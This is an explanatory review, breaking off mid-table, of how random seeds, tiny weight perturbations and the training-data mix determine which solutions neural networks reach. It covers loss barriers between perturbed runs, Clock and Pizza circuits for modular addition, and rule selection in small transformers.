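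5. Compare the two final networks.

Without a perturbation, the copies ended up identical, so any final difference must come from the one change and how training responded to it. Researchers can also make this change much smaller or larger than ordinary training noise. If anything, the method understates how unstable normal training is, since the ongoing noise in Frankle's procedure produced barriers at least as high.

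Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights either along the gradient on a randomly chosen batch of examples, which imitates an extra training step, or with Gaussian noise, which spreads the change over all directions.

The main experiment used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a perturbation with σ = 0.0001 led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight out of about a million was also enough, though this change was far smaller than hardware noise. The same perturbations had much less effect after 125 steps (0.5 per cent of training), when the learning rate was still rising during warm-up. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10 per cent produced any barrier.

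At the start of training, perturbations along the batch gradient and Gaussian perturbations both led to high barriers, which suggests that the instability depends mainly on the state of the network and not on the particular change. Later, the batch-gradient perturbations did more damage than the Gaussian ones.

In another experiment, Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then introduced randomness. The final accuracies varied almost as much as before, which seems to conflict with this emphasis on the first steps. However, the runs received new randomness at every step after epoch 50, and the experiment measured accuracy instead of barriers. The results are compatible if early training largely determines which valley a network reaches and later noise continues to affect its predictions on individual images.

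### Whether the runs differ in function

Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the instability produces real functional differences.

They say a more expensive search might find a better order, but they think this is unlikely because the same kind of search does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. Here the networks started from the same or nearly the same weights, and the search did not lower the barriers.

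That argument is indirect, but two other measurements support it. Angular CKA, which ignores the order of neurons, showed larger differences after earlier and larger perturbations, and these differences were greater when the barriers were higher. Kwok and colleagues also averaged the outputs of the original and perturbed networks. The more the networks' activations differed, the more accurate the average was on test images. Averaging identical outputs would have changed nothing. These tests show that the functions differ, but they don't identify the features or circuits responsible.

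### Settings that steady or unsettle training

The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. Kwok and colleagues found that extending the warm-up from 2 to 20 per cent of training made the ResNets more stable, as did increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 examples. The single change that increased stability most was switching to a wider network with only 8 layers and a similar number of weights. Kwok and colleagues suggest that this is because very wide networks train almost like linear models, for which the loss is convex. Stability fell with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. All versions reached a test accuracy of 88 to 90 per cent, and the barriers did not correlate with the small differences in final performance.

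The evidence for two of these effects is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text says that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, but an appendix says the reverse of both. Bali and colleagues found that weight decay made attention heads more similar across seeds. The results for warm-up, width and Adam don't have this contradiction.

None of the settings removed the early sensitivity. Combining the wide, shallow network with the longer warm-up reduced it more than either change alone, but perturbations at the start of training still led to barriers.

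### Fine-tuning

Pre-trained networks are generally much more stable than randomly initialised ones. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started from a late checkpoint, even a 1 per cent perturbation near the beginning of fine-tuning produced a barrier of 0.00. The copies' weights still ended far apart within the same valley, at a distance of about 39.4 after a 0.001 per cent perturbation and 40.4 after a 1 per cent perturbation.

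For language models, longer pre-training sometimes had the opposite effect. Kwok and colleagues used MultiBERT, a set of reproductions of Google's 2018 language model BERT with checkpoints saved throughout training. They fine-tuned checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps on five tasks. The last checkpoint led to the highest barriers on two of them, QNLI (determining whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (determining whether one text follows from another).

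OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Its three checkpoints came after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training, and the later ones tended to have higher barriers. The effect may extend beyond language. An image transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had barriers about ten times as high as one without it.

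Kwok and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfit their pre-training data, which would make them brittle when fine-tuned. They note that before fine-tuning, the final MultiBERT checkpoint scored 44 per cent on QNLI, compared with 54 per cent for the earliest. This is weak evidence, because QNLI has only two possible answers and the models had not yet learned the task, so both scores are close to what guessing would give. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate, at 91 per cent against 84 per cent for the earliest, so lower stability did not mean worse performance. The fine-tuning results average only two runs per setting, and smaller differences between checkpoints may be due to chance.

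### How fast the difference grows

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, in which small differences typically grow exponentially. A short calculation shows why one might expect the same here. Let δ be the difference between the weights of the two copies. As long as it is small, a step of gradient descent changes it to

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)δₜ

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1. A curvature of 5 halves the difference at every step. A curvature of −1, where the loss bends downwards, multiplies it by 1.1, which amounts to a factor of nearly 14,000 after 100 steps. A curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so the difference changes sign and grows because each step overshoots.

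If this approximation held throughout training, the distance between the copies could grow exponentially, and a perturbation ten times as large would leave them ten times as far apart. Kwok and colleagues instead found that distances and barriers increased during training, but not exponentially, and that the curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly indistinguishable. They did not determine what drives the growth.

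However, *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) found clear exponential growth for about 30 epochs in a small fully connected network. One possible explanation is that exponential growth lasts only while the difference is tiny, and that larger networks pass through this phase quickly. The accuracy gaps that Summers and Dinneen saw in the first three epochs would fit this explanation, but neither of the two later papers tests it.

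In the same work on small networks, sensitivity to small differences accompanied faster training and may have contributed to it. As the learning rate rose, nearby runs diverged exponentially from a growing share of starting points. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the networks reached 90 per cent validation accuracy in the fewest epochs at about the learning rates where this share approached 100 per cent. Lowering the learning rate to avoid divergence would therefore slow training.

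### The case that the variation is harmless

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed that training is extremely sensitive to tiny initial changes but disputed the practical importance of this sensitivity. Multiplying one random weight by 1.001 at the start of a 128-epoch run produced a network that disagreed with the original on 5.14 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for pairs with entirely different seeds. Jordan argues that such networks are almost equally good, and the paper's first version, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), described the variance as "harmless and inevitable" in its subtitle.

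Evidence suggesting that this variation is harmless comes from 60,000 runs of the same 64-epoch training. The most and least accurate networks differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. To check whether some seeds are better than others, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage was almost entirely luck.

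Accuracy on a finite test set can vary even if all networks are equally good. Suppose that a share εᵢ of runs misclassify image i, and that errors on different images are independent. The variance of accuracy on n images is then

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-epoch runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual value was 0.149. From this small excess, Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points if accuracy were measured on an unlimited supply of similar images. A follow-up, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), used 10,000 runs per setting and again found that this underlying variance was small, at most a fifth of the variance on the test set.

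The word "inevitable" refers to a regularity that Yiding Jiang and colleagues had discovered. In a task with two classes, take all the images that a share q of runs assign to the first class. About a share q of these images really do belong to it. A randomly chosen run then errs on them with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

For each image, the variance between runs is q(1 − q), or half the error rate. If the underlying accuracy hardly varies, the variance in accuracy on a test set of n images is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n. An error rate of 5 per cent on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

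By the same algebra, two runs disagree on one of these images with probability 2q(1 − q), which equals the error rate, so two networks that are each wrong on 5 per cent of images will disagree on about 5 per cent. Jordan's argument that the variation is "harmless" is about average accuracy, so it doesn't imply that two runs treat the same person or image alike. It also provides no evidence about internal structure, because the data are all predictions.

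Disagreement on individual cases can matter even when average performance stays the same. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that conflicting predictions leave users unsure how to act, and that replacing a model can disrupt systems built around the old one's predictions. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) compares single networks with the average of many runs and finds that networks with similar validation accuracy can differ in how well they represent that average.

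Performance on particular groups may also vary more than average performance. Zhuang and colleagues found little variation in overall accuracy but much more within single classes. In a set of celebrity photographs, the variation was disproportionately large for men and older people, groups with few positive training examples. This does not necessarily contradict Jordan. If a class had a tenth of the test images and the same error rate as the full set, chance alone would make the standard deviation of its accuracy about 3.2 (√10) times as large. Applying Jordan's estimate to each group could separate this noise from real differences between networks. The same caution applies to the finding by Ganesh and colleagues, cited in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), that measures of fairness between groups varied substantially across runs.

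Jordan also found two exceptions where networks really differed in quality, one of which was unstable fine-tuning. Over 1,000 runs on a paraphrase recognition task, the estimated standard deviation of underlying accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-Base but 2.08 for the larger BERT-Large.

The other exception was out-of-distribution data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images, but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Networks that did well on sketches also tended to do somewhat better on another collection that contains many sketch-like images, but had no detectable advantage on ObjectNet, which also differs from the training data. This suggests that the runs differed in specific abilities, such as recognising drawings, rather than in a general ability to handle unfamiliar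 images.

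## How the starting weights select a solution: networks that learn modular addition

The experiments on image networks show that tiny differences at the start of training lead to different networks, but they don't link particular starting weights to particular features. Researchers have come closest to making that link for modular addition, where a network receives two whole numbers a and b and must output (a + b) mod p, the remainder when their sum is divided by p. For example, (5 + 4) mod 7 = 2. There are only p² possible inputs, and trained networks usually solve the task with waves whose frequencies researchers can read from the weights.

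### Adding numbers with waves

A network gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and chooses the candidate with the highest one. It can solve the task by computing

logit(c) = Σ over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the frequencies k are a few whole numbers between 1 and (p − 1)/2. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p. Wrong answers score less, and adding frequencies widens the gap. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the logits are:

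| Frequencies used | c = 2 (right) | c = 1 or 3 | c = 0 or 4 | c = 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If p is prime, no frequency suits the task better than another. For example, multiplying every number by 3 (mod 7) turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 1 + 5 = 6, which is also correct, and the same renumbering turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. The choice of frequencies must therefore come from something random, such as the starting weights or the selection of training examples.

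How much this choice matters depends on how many frequencies a network learns. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks with one hidden layer learn all the available frequencies if each number has its own input neuron. With a second hidden layer, or with a trainable embedding (a learned list of values for each number), networks learn only a few. McCracken and colleagues do not know why. For p = 59, there are 29 frequencies and 118,755 ways to choose five of them. If two runs each learned five at random, they would share fewer than one on average.

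Some sets of frequencies also give a lower loss than others. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built networks for p = 23 with a fixed budget of 128 neurons and tried every set of four frequencies. The average loss was 0.029, with a standard deviation of 0.016 across sets. With all 11 frequencies, the loss was practically zero.

### Clock and Pizza

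A network has to get from separate waves in a and b to a wave in a + b. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer and described how it did this. Writing w for 2πk/p, they found that the network places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa). They concluded that it then multiplies the coordinates of the two points:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

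sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

This amounts to adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or one o'clock.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza. It starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two points:

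midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at (0.50, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1). Their midpoint, (0.25, 0.07), lies inside the circle in the direction 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

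Averaging requires no multiplication, and the network can approximately double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. Multiplying two inputs is harder for ReLUs, but attention can do it because the attention weights depend on the tokens and multiply the information copied from them.

For a single frequency, the two procedures produce these logits:

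Clock: logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10 with only one frequency. Other frequencies compensate for these failures, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

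Zhong and colleagues developed two tests based on these formulas. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the cosine between the two gradients, averaged over many triples (a, b, c). A Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients are equal and the score is 1. In a Clock, the response to a depends on b, so they generally differ. Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the right answer depends on a − b:

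q = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

If that logit depends only on a − b, all pairs with the same difference have the same logit and q is 0. Scores below about 0.4 are typical of a Pizza and higher scores of a Clock. Zhong and colleagues applied both tests to two one-layer transformers trained with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight and so can't multiply.

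| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Keeping only one circle in the constant-attention network reduced its accuracy to 32.8 per cent. The errors occurred at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits from each isolated circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

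Zhong and colleagues tested what selects the algorithm by mixing the two kinds of attention. They replaced each table of attention weights M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a table of ones and α, the attention rate, is a number from 0 to 1. They trained many one-layer transformers with different attention rates and widths from 32 to 512. Low rates mostly led to Pizzas and high rates to Clocks, with a fairly sharp transition that came at a higher rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that greater width helps the linear layers more than attention, because a wider layer passes on longer vectors while each attention weight remains a single number.

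This map of settings includes only the networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which were a minority. They made up 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues did not work out the algorithms of these networks in detail, but they suggest that some networks near the transition are hybrids, with a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

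Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the hidden layer of a Pizza network doubles the angle. Each neuron responds to one wave with its own phase φ, meaning how far the wave is shifted along the axis, and its output weights form a wave with twice that phase. If the phases are spread evenly, the sum over all neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

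where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The parts of the ReLU's output that don't help cancel when added over all phases. Two seeds can therefore assign entirely different phases to their neurons and still compute nearly the same sum, as long as both cover the circle evenly.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues accept that the Clock and Pizza circuits differ in detail but argue that both carry out one abstract algorithm, just as programmers can implement breadth-first search with different data structures. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Since 91 =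 7 × 13, only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers.

A prime p has no such divisors, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. For p = 7, a wave with frequency 1 that peaks at 0 is positive for the answers 6, 0 and 1, and one with frequency 3 is positive for 5, 0 and 2. Only 0 belongs to both sets. In this account, each neuron responds to one approximate coset, and the output layer finds the answer these cosets share.

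They also prove how many frequencies this takes. If a network chooses m frequencies at random from those available for modulus n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Eight frequencies are enough for n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.25, and 14 are enough for a modulus 100 times as large. In line with the theorem, the number of frequencies in trained Clock, Pizza and plain feedforward networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Replacing the neurons by fitted waves left accuracy unchanged in most of the settings that McCracken and colleagues tried. Sums of a wave in a and a wave in b were enough in feedforward networks of every depth, but the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

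Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. They start from the observation that a first-layer neuron's value before the ReLU is usually close to

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

where φ_L and φ_R are the phases for the two inputs. They prove that if the two phases agree in every neuron, the activations of all neurons with the same frequency form a disc, which is the set of midpoints in the Pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's circle, because that would require products of waves in a and b.

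A neuron whose phases agree responds most strongly when a = b, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded where each neuron's response peaked in hundreds of networks. The peaks clustered similarly near a = b in transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions, was 0.03 between the two groups of transformers, but 0.20 and 0.17 between each of these groups and feedforward networks that receive the two embeddings side by side. They also analysed the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In one of its groups of neurons, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the activations formed the same disc as in the Pizza network.

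Some of the paper's own results suggest otherwise. The MMD between the same two groups of transformers was 0.77 on gradient symmetricity, a large difference, though the groups overlapped. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain an additional wave in a + b, because attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. That wave distinguishes a Clock from a Pizza. The networks with ordinary attention had a wide range of scores, which suggests a difference of degree. The two groups were also trained with different learning rates and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

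The output tests also have a weakness. Yip and colleagues note that the logits of supposed Pizza networks are closer to the Clock formula than to the Pizza formula. They attribute this to the networks' additional use of waves at twice each main frequency, which compensate when a and b are nearly opposite. A network can therefore lose the Pizza's typical dependence on a − b without multiplying anything. Zhong and colleagues had seen such additional circles but thought they contributed little, because the circles alone gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy. They could still help on exactly the pairs where the main circles fail.

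One could settle the factual question by taking a network with ordinary attention and fixing its attention weights at their average over all inputs, so that attention can still add the embeddings but no longer multiply them. If the network still solved the task and its logits kept the same pattern, the Pizza account would be sufficient. If performance collapsed, that would show that the network depends on multiplication, even if its first-layer activations look like a disc.

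The disagreement with McCracken and colleagues, by contrast, is mostly about the level of description, since they don't deny that the circuits differ. Whether two circuits count as the same depends on which details an interpretation includes, as with the sorting algorithms that count as the same when described as "sort, then test". Predicting how a network responds to the removal of attention requires the distinction between Clock and Pizza, but the abstract account is more useful for predicting how many frequencies the network will use.

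### How the frequencies compete

Neither side disputes that individual neurons specialise in particular frequencies. He and colleagues explain how a neuron acquires its frequency. They trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention on all sums for p = 23. After training, the input and output weights of each neuron formed waves of one frequency k:

input weight for number j = α cos(2πkj/p + φ)

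output weight for answer j = β cos(2πkj/p + ψ)

with ψ = 2φ. The doubled phase is easiest to understand if the neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. Squaring cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) produces, among other terms, the wave cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). The output weights favour the right answer most strongly when they have the same phase as this wave.

At the start of training, each neuron's random weights are a mixture of all 11 frequencies, and each frequency has its own magnitudes α and β and phases φ and ψ. The mismatch D = 2φ − ψ measures how far the output phase is from its ideal value. It can be expressed as an angle between 0° and 180°, taking the shorter way round the circle. While the weights are small, they change approximately according to

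dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

The last equation has a plus sign where He and colleagues' paper prints a minus, because the plus follows from their separate equations for the two phases. Each frequency's equations contain only its own values, so the frequencies grow without affecting one another. Growth is faster when the mismatch is small, and larger magnitudes speed up both growth and the reduction of the mismatch. If a frequency's mismatch exceeds 90°, its magnitudes shrink at first because cos D is negative. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start with the same magnitudes, the one that starts with the smallest mismatch will, with high probability, dominate the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

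For example, suppose three frequencies in one neuron start with α = β = κ and mismatches of 30°, 60° and 120°. Solving the equations numerically gives the following values of β relative to its starting value, with time in units of 1/(pκ):

| Time | Mismatch 30° | Mismatch 60° | Mismatch 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
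| 0.62 | 32 | 9.1 | 1.9 |

For most of this time the 30° frequency is only slightly larger than the 60° one, but growth accelerates so sharply that this small lead becomes a large ratio. The 120° frequency first shrinks to 0.97 and does not regain its starting size until time 0.23. By then its mismatch has fallen to 60°, so it then follows the same course as the 60° frequency, but later.

Under the same equations, the result depends heavily on the starting magnitudes being equal. If both magnitudes of a frequency are 10 per cent larger, it develops 10 per cent faster. In this example, the 60° frequency would overtake the 30° one if it started more than about 6 per cent larger, and the 120° frequency would need to start about 42 per cent larger. With ordinary Gaussian starting weights, the standard deviation of these magnitudes is about half their mean, so a prediction for a normally initialised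 network has to account for magnitude as well as mismatch. This is consistent with an example from He and colleagues, in which the winning frequency in a neuron with fully random small weights began with a comparatively large magnitude and a small mismatch.

The proof also assumes that neurons square their inputs, that training takes infinitely small steps on all p² sums, and that the starting weights are small enough for the network to give every answer almost the same probability. The neurons don't influence one another under this last condition. Squaring is a poor choice in practice, because a few well-aligned neurons grow much faster than the rest and training becomes unstable.

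Some evidence suggests that the theory carries over to ReLUs. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of a trained network with squaring, its accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. When they replaced them with a function that passes the input on unchanged, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, the level expected from guessing. A ReLU neuron that starts with a single frequency mostly keeps it, although small amounts of other frequencies appear. In the input weights, the added frequencies are mainly three and five times the original. The push towards r times the original frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r², which is a ninth when r is three.

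Holding back some of the sums for testing changes the course of training. Trained on three quarters of the sums with strong weight decay, the network first memorised its examples and solved the held-out sums only much later, a delay known as grokking. The frequencies in each neuron still grew at different rates during memorisation, but the weaker ones remained as noise until weight decay removed them, leaving the dominant one. The early competition still seems to influence the result, but the proof does not cover this case. A direct test would count how often the starting magnitudes and mismatches correctly predict each neuron's final frequency in a normally initialised ReLU network.

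Even if we could predict every neuron perfectly, we might learn little about the network as a whole. In the networks with 512 neurons, all 11 frequencies were present and the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly. A different seed would mostly change which neuron has which frequency, and reordering the neurons would undo much of that difference. The seed has a larger effect on networks with trainable embeddings, which learn only a few frequencies. All neurons in such a network use the same embedding, so their competitions are probably not independent, and the theory doesn't predict which frequencies survive.

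### Weak and strong universality in other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The ways to shuffle five cards form another group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on several groups to test the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits.

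Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. For modular addition, each frequency gives a representation that turns every number into a rotation. They concluded that all their networks drew on the same family of representations, but which ones a network learned, and in what order, varied with the seed. They took this as evidence for weak universality, under which networks share a family of possible features and circuits, and against strong universality, under which similar training always produces the same ones. Modular addition fits this pattern if the wave-based solutions count as the family and the frequencies as the members that vary.

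Later work disputes which circuits make up the family. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets are the common structure for all groups. The evidence so far comes from modular addition and permutations, and they have not tested the groups between these two extremes.

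## How the data mix decides which rule or circuit forms

In the modular addition experiments, the data allowed different frequencies, and the starting weights determined which ones the network used. The proportions of different examples in the training data can also determine which rule a network learns when several rules fit every example. With some mixes, nearly all seeds lead to the same rule, while with others the rule depends on the seed.

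### Two rules for forming questions

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary to the front (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", and all the training questions were ambiguous in this way. The out-of-distribution test used sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", on which the linear rule scores 0 per cent and the hierarchical rule 100 per cent.

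The test sentence is center-embedded, meaning that a clause separates the subject from its verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as the training example, the extra clause comes at the end. Center-embedded questions would have revealed the correct rule, so the network saw center-embedded sentences only in a second training task, repeating statements word for word. Qin and colleagues varied the data mix within this copying task and kept the questions the same.

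Copying doesn't require choosing between the two rules, but it may affect how the network processes sentences, because the network also learned to predict each word of the statement from the words before it. In the right-branching sentences, the verb directly follows its subject, so the previous word is enough to get the verb right. In a center-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of the subject across a whole clause. Qin and colleagues argue from behavioural evidence that a tree-like structure does this more efficiently and carries over to questions.

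The runs for every mix used the same 50 seeds, and all of them answered the in-distribution questions perfectly. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when the mix had no center-embedded statements to copy, but most did when those were the only statements.

They then trained networks on five data mixes, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements. Replacing 1 per cent of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely. With 10 per cent right-branching statements, the runs that behaved consistently over training fell into two groups, one with out-of-distribution accuracy near 0 per cent and the other near 100 per cent. When right-branching statements dominated, networks consistently followed the linear rule.

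To measure how consistently a run behaved, Qin and colleagues tested it every 2,000 steps and averaged the changes in out-of-distribution accuracy, a quantity called total variation:

TV = (1/n) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here n is the number of checkpoints, 150 for a run of 300,000 steps. A run that rises once from 0 to 100 per cent has a TV of about 0.007, while one that keeps alternating between 20 and 80 per cent has a TV of 0.6.

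In all five mixes, the stable runs ended at 0 or 100 per cent accuracy, and unstable runs were more common when neither kind of statement dominated. This is partly arithmetic, because accuracy that stays at 0 or 100 per cent has no variation. But a run that stayed at 50 per cent would also have no variation, and no run did so. For the unstable runs, the final score depends partly on when training stops. On the original data, all runs spent a period at 0 per cent after the training loss had levelled off, and many then swung widely between low and high accuracy.

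### How many sentence structures it takes

The effect also depended on the diversity of the copied statements, which Qin and colleagues measured by the number of different syntax trees. For example, "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. They kept all 50,000 statements center-embedded and varied only the number of trees:

| Different syntax trees | Training | Result |
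|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | No general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Varies between seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable | Hierarchical rule |

Networks trained on the least diverse data memorised structures. When all the statements shared one syntax tree, networks applied the hierarchical rule to questions with that tree or a similar one, but were only about 25 per cent accurate on very different trees, which is roughly chance. Therefore, unless the data are diverse enough, stable training does not indicate that a network has learned a general rule.

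The same three regimes appeared when 99 per cent of the statements were right-branching and only the trees in the remaining 1 per cent varied, except that the most diverse data now led to the linear rule. Networks trained without this 1 per cent learned no rule and had an accuracy of about 25 per cent. Even the linear rule therefore required a few center-embedded sentences, apparently because they made the data diverse enough to discourage memorising.

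### Answering from the prompt or from the weights

Data diversity has a similar effect on whether a transformer relies on its prompt. If a text mentions "Alan Baker" several times, a language model can complete the next "Alan" by copying "Baker" from the text (in-context learning) or by answering "Turing", the name that often followed "Alan" in its training data (in-weights learning). When the prompt also uses the usual name, both strategies give the right answer.

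In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning emerged more readily when the training data contained many rare items, when items recurred within a prompt, and when the meaning of each item varied. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived these effects from the gradient. They studied a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feedforward layers. Its task was to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt.

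The network can complete the pair with an induction head, which copies the partner from the prompt, or with a stored map from each common token to its usual partner. Musat and colleagues describe the stored map with one number and the induction head with three. When they restricted training to these four numbers, both abilities developed much as they do in the full network.

The stored map forms first because only one number has to change. From then on, prompts that it answers correctly produce almost no loss, so they contribute almost nothing to learning the induction head. The useful prompts are those that ask about a rare token, a share f_r of the data, and those in which a common token has an unusual partner, a share f_v of the rest. The stored map therefore multiplies the induction head's gradient by about

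f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

If 10 per cent of the tokens are rare and 10 per cent of the common ones have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head would take about five times as long to form with plain gradient descent. If there are no rare tokens or unusual partners, the factor is 0 and the induction head receives almost no training signal.

Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times among many irrelevant ones, the gradient is about b times as large, because each copy provides the same evidence. The proofs assume a simplified transformer in which training does not change what each head copies, but they show how the data mix can change the speed of learning while both strategies remain correct.

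### Four strategies for Markov chains

The number of distinct tasks in the training data also affects which strategy a network learns. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which move between states at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They generated K fixed chains with 10 states each and drew every training sequence from one of them. The network had to predict each next state without being told which chain had produced the sequence.

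A network can memorise the K chains and work out which one produced the sequence, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. In either case it can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs. For example, in the sequence A B A B A B A, single-state counts slightly favour A as the next state, but pair counts favour B because B has followed every earlier A. These choices give four strategies:

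| Strategy | How it predicts | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
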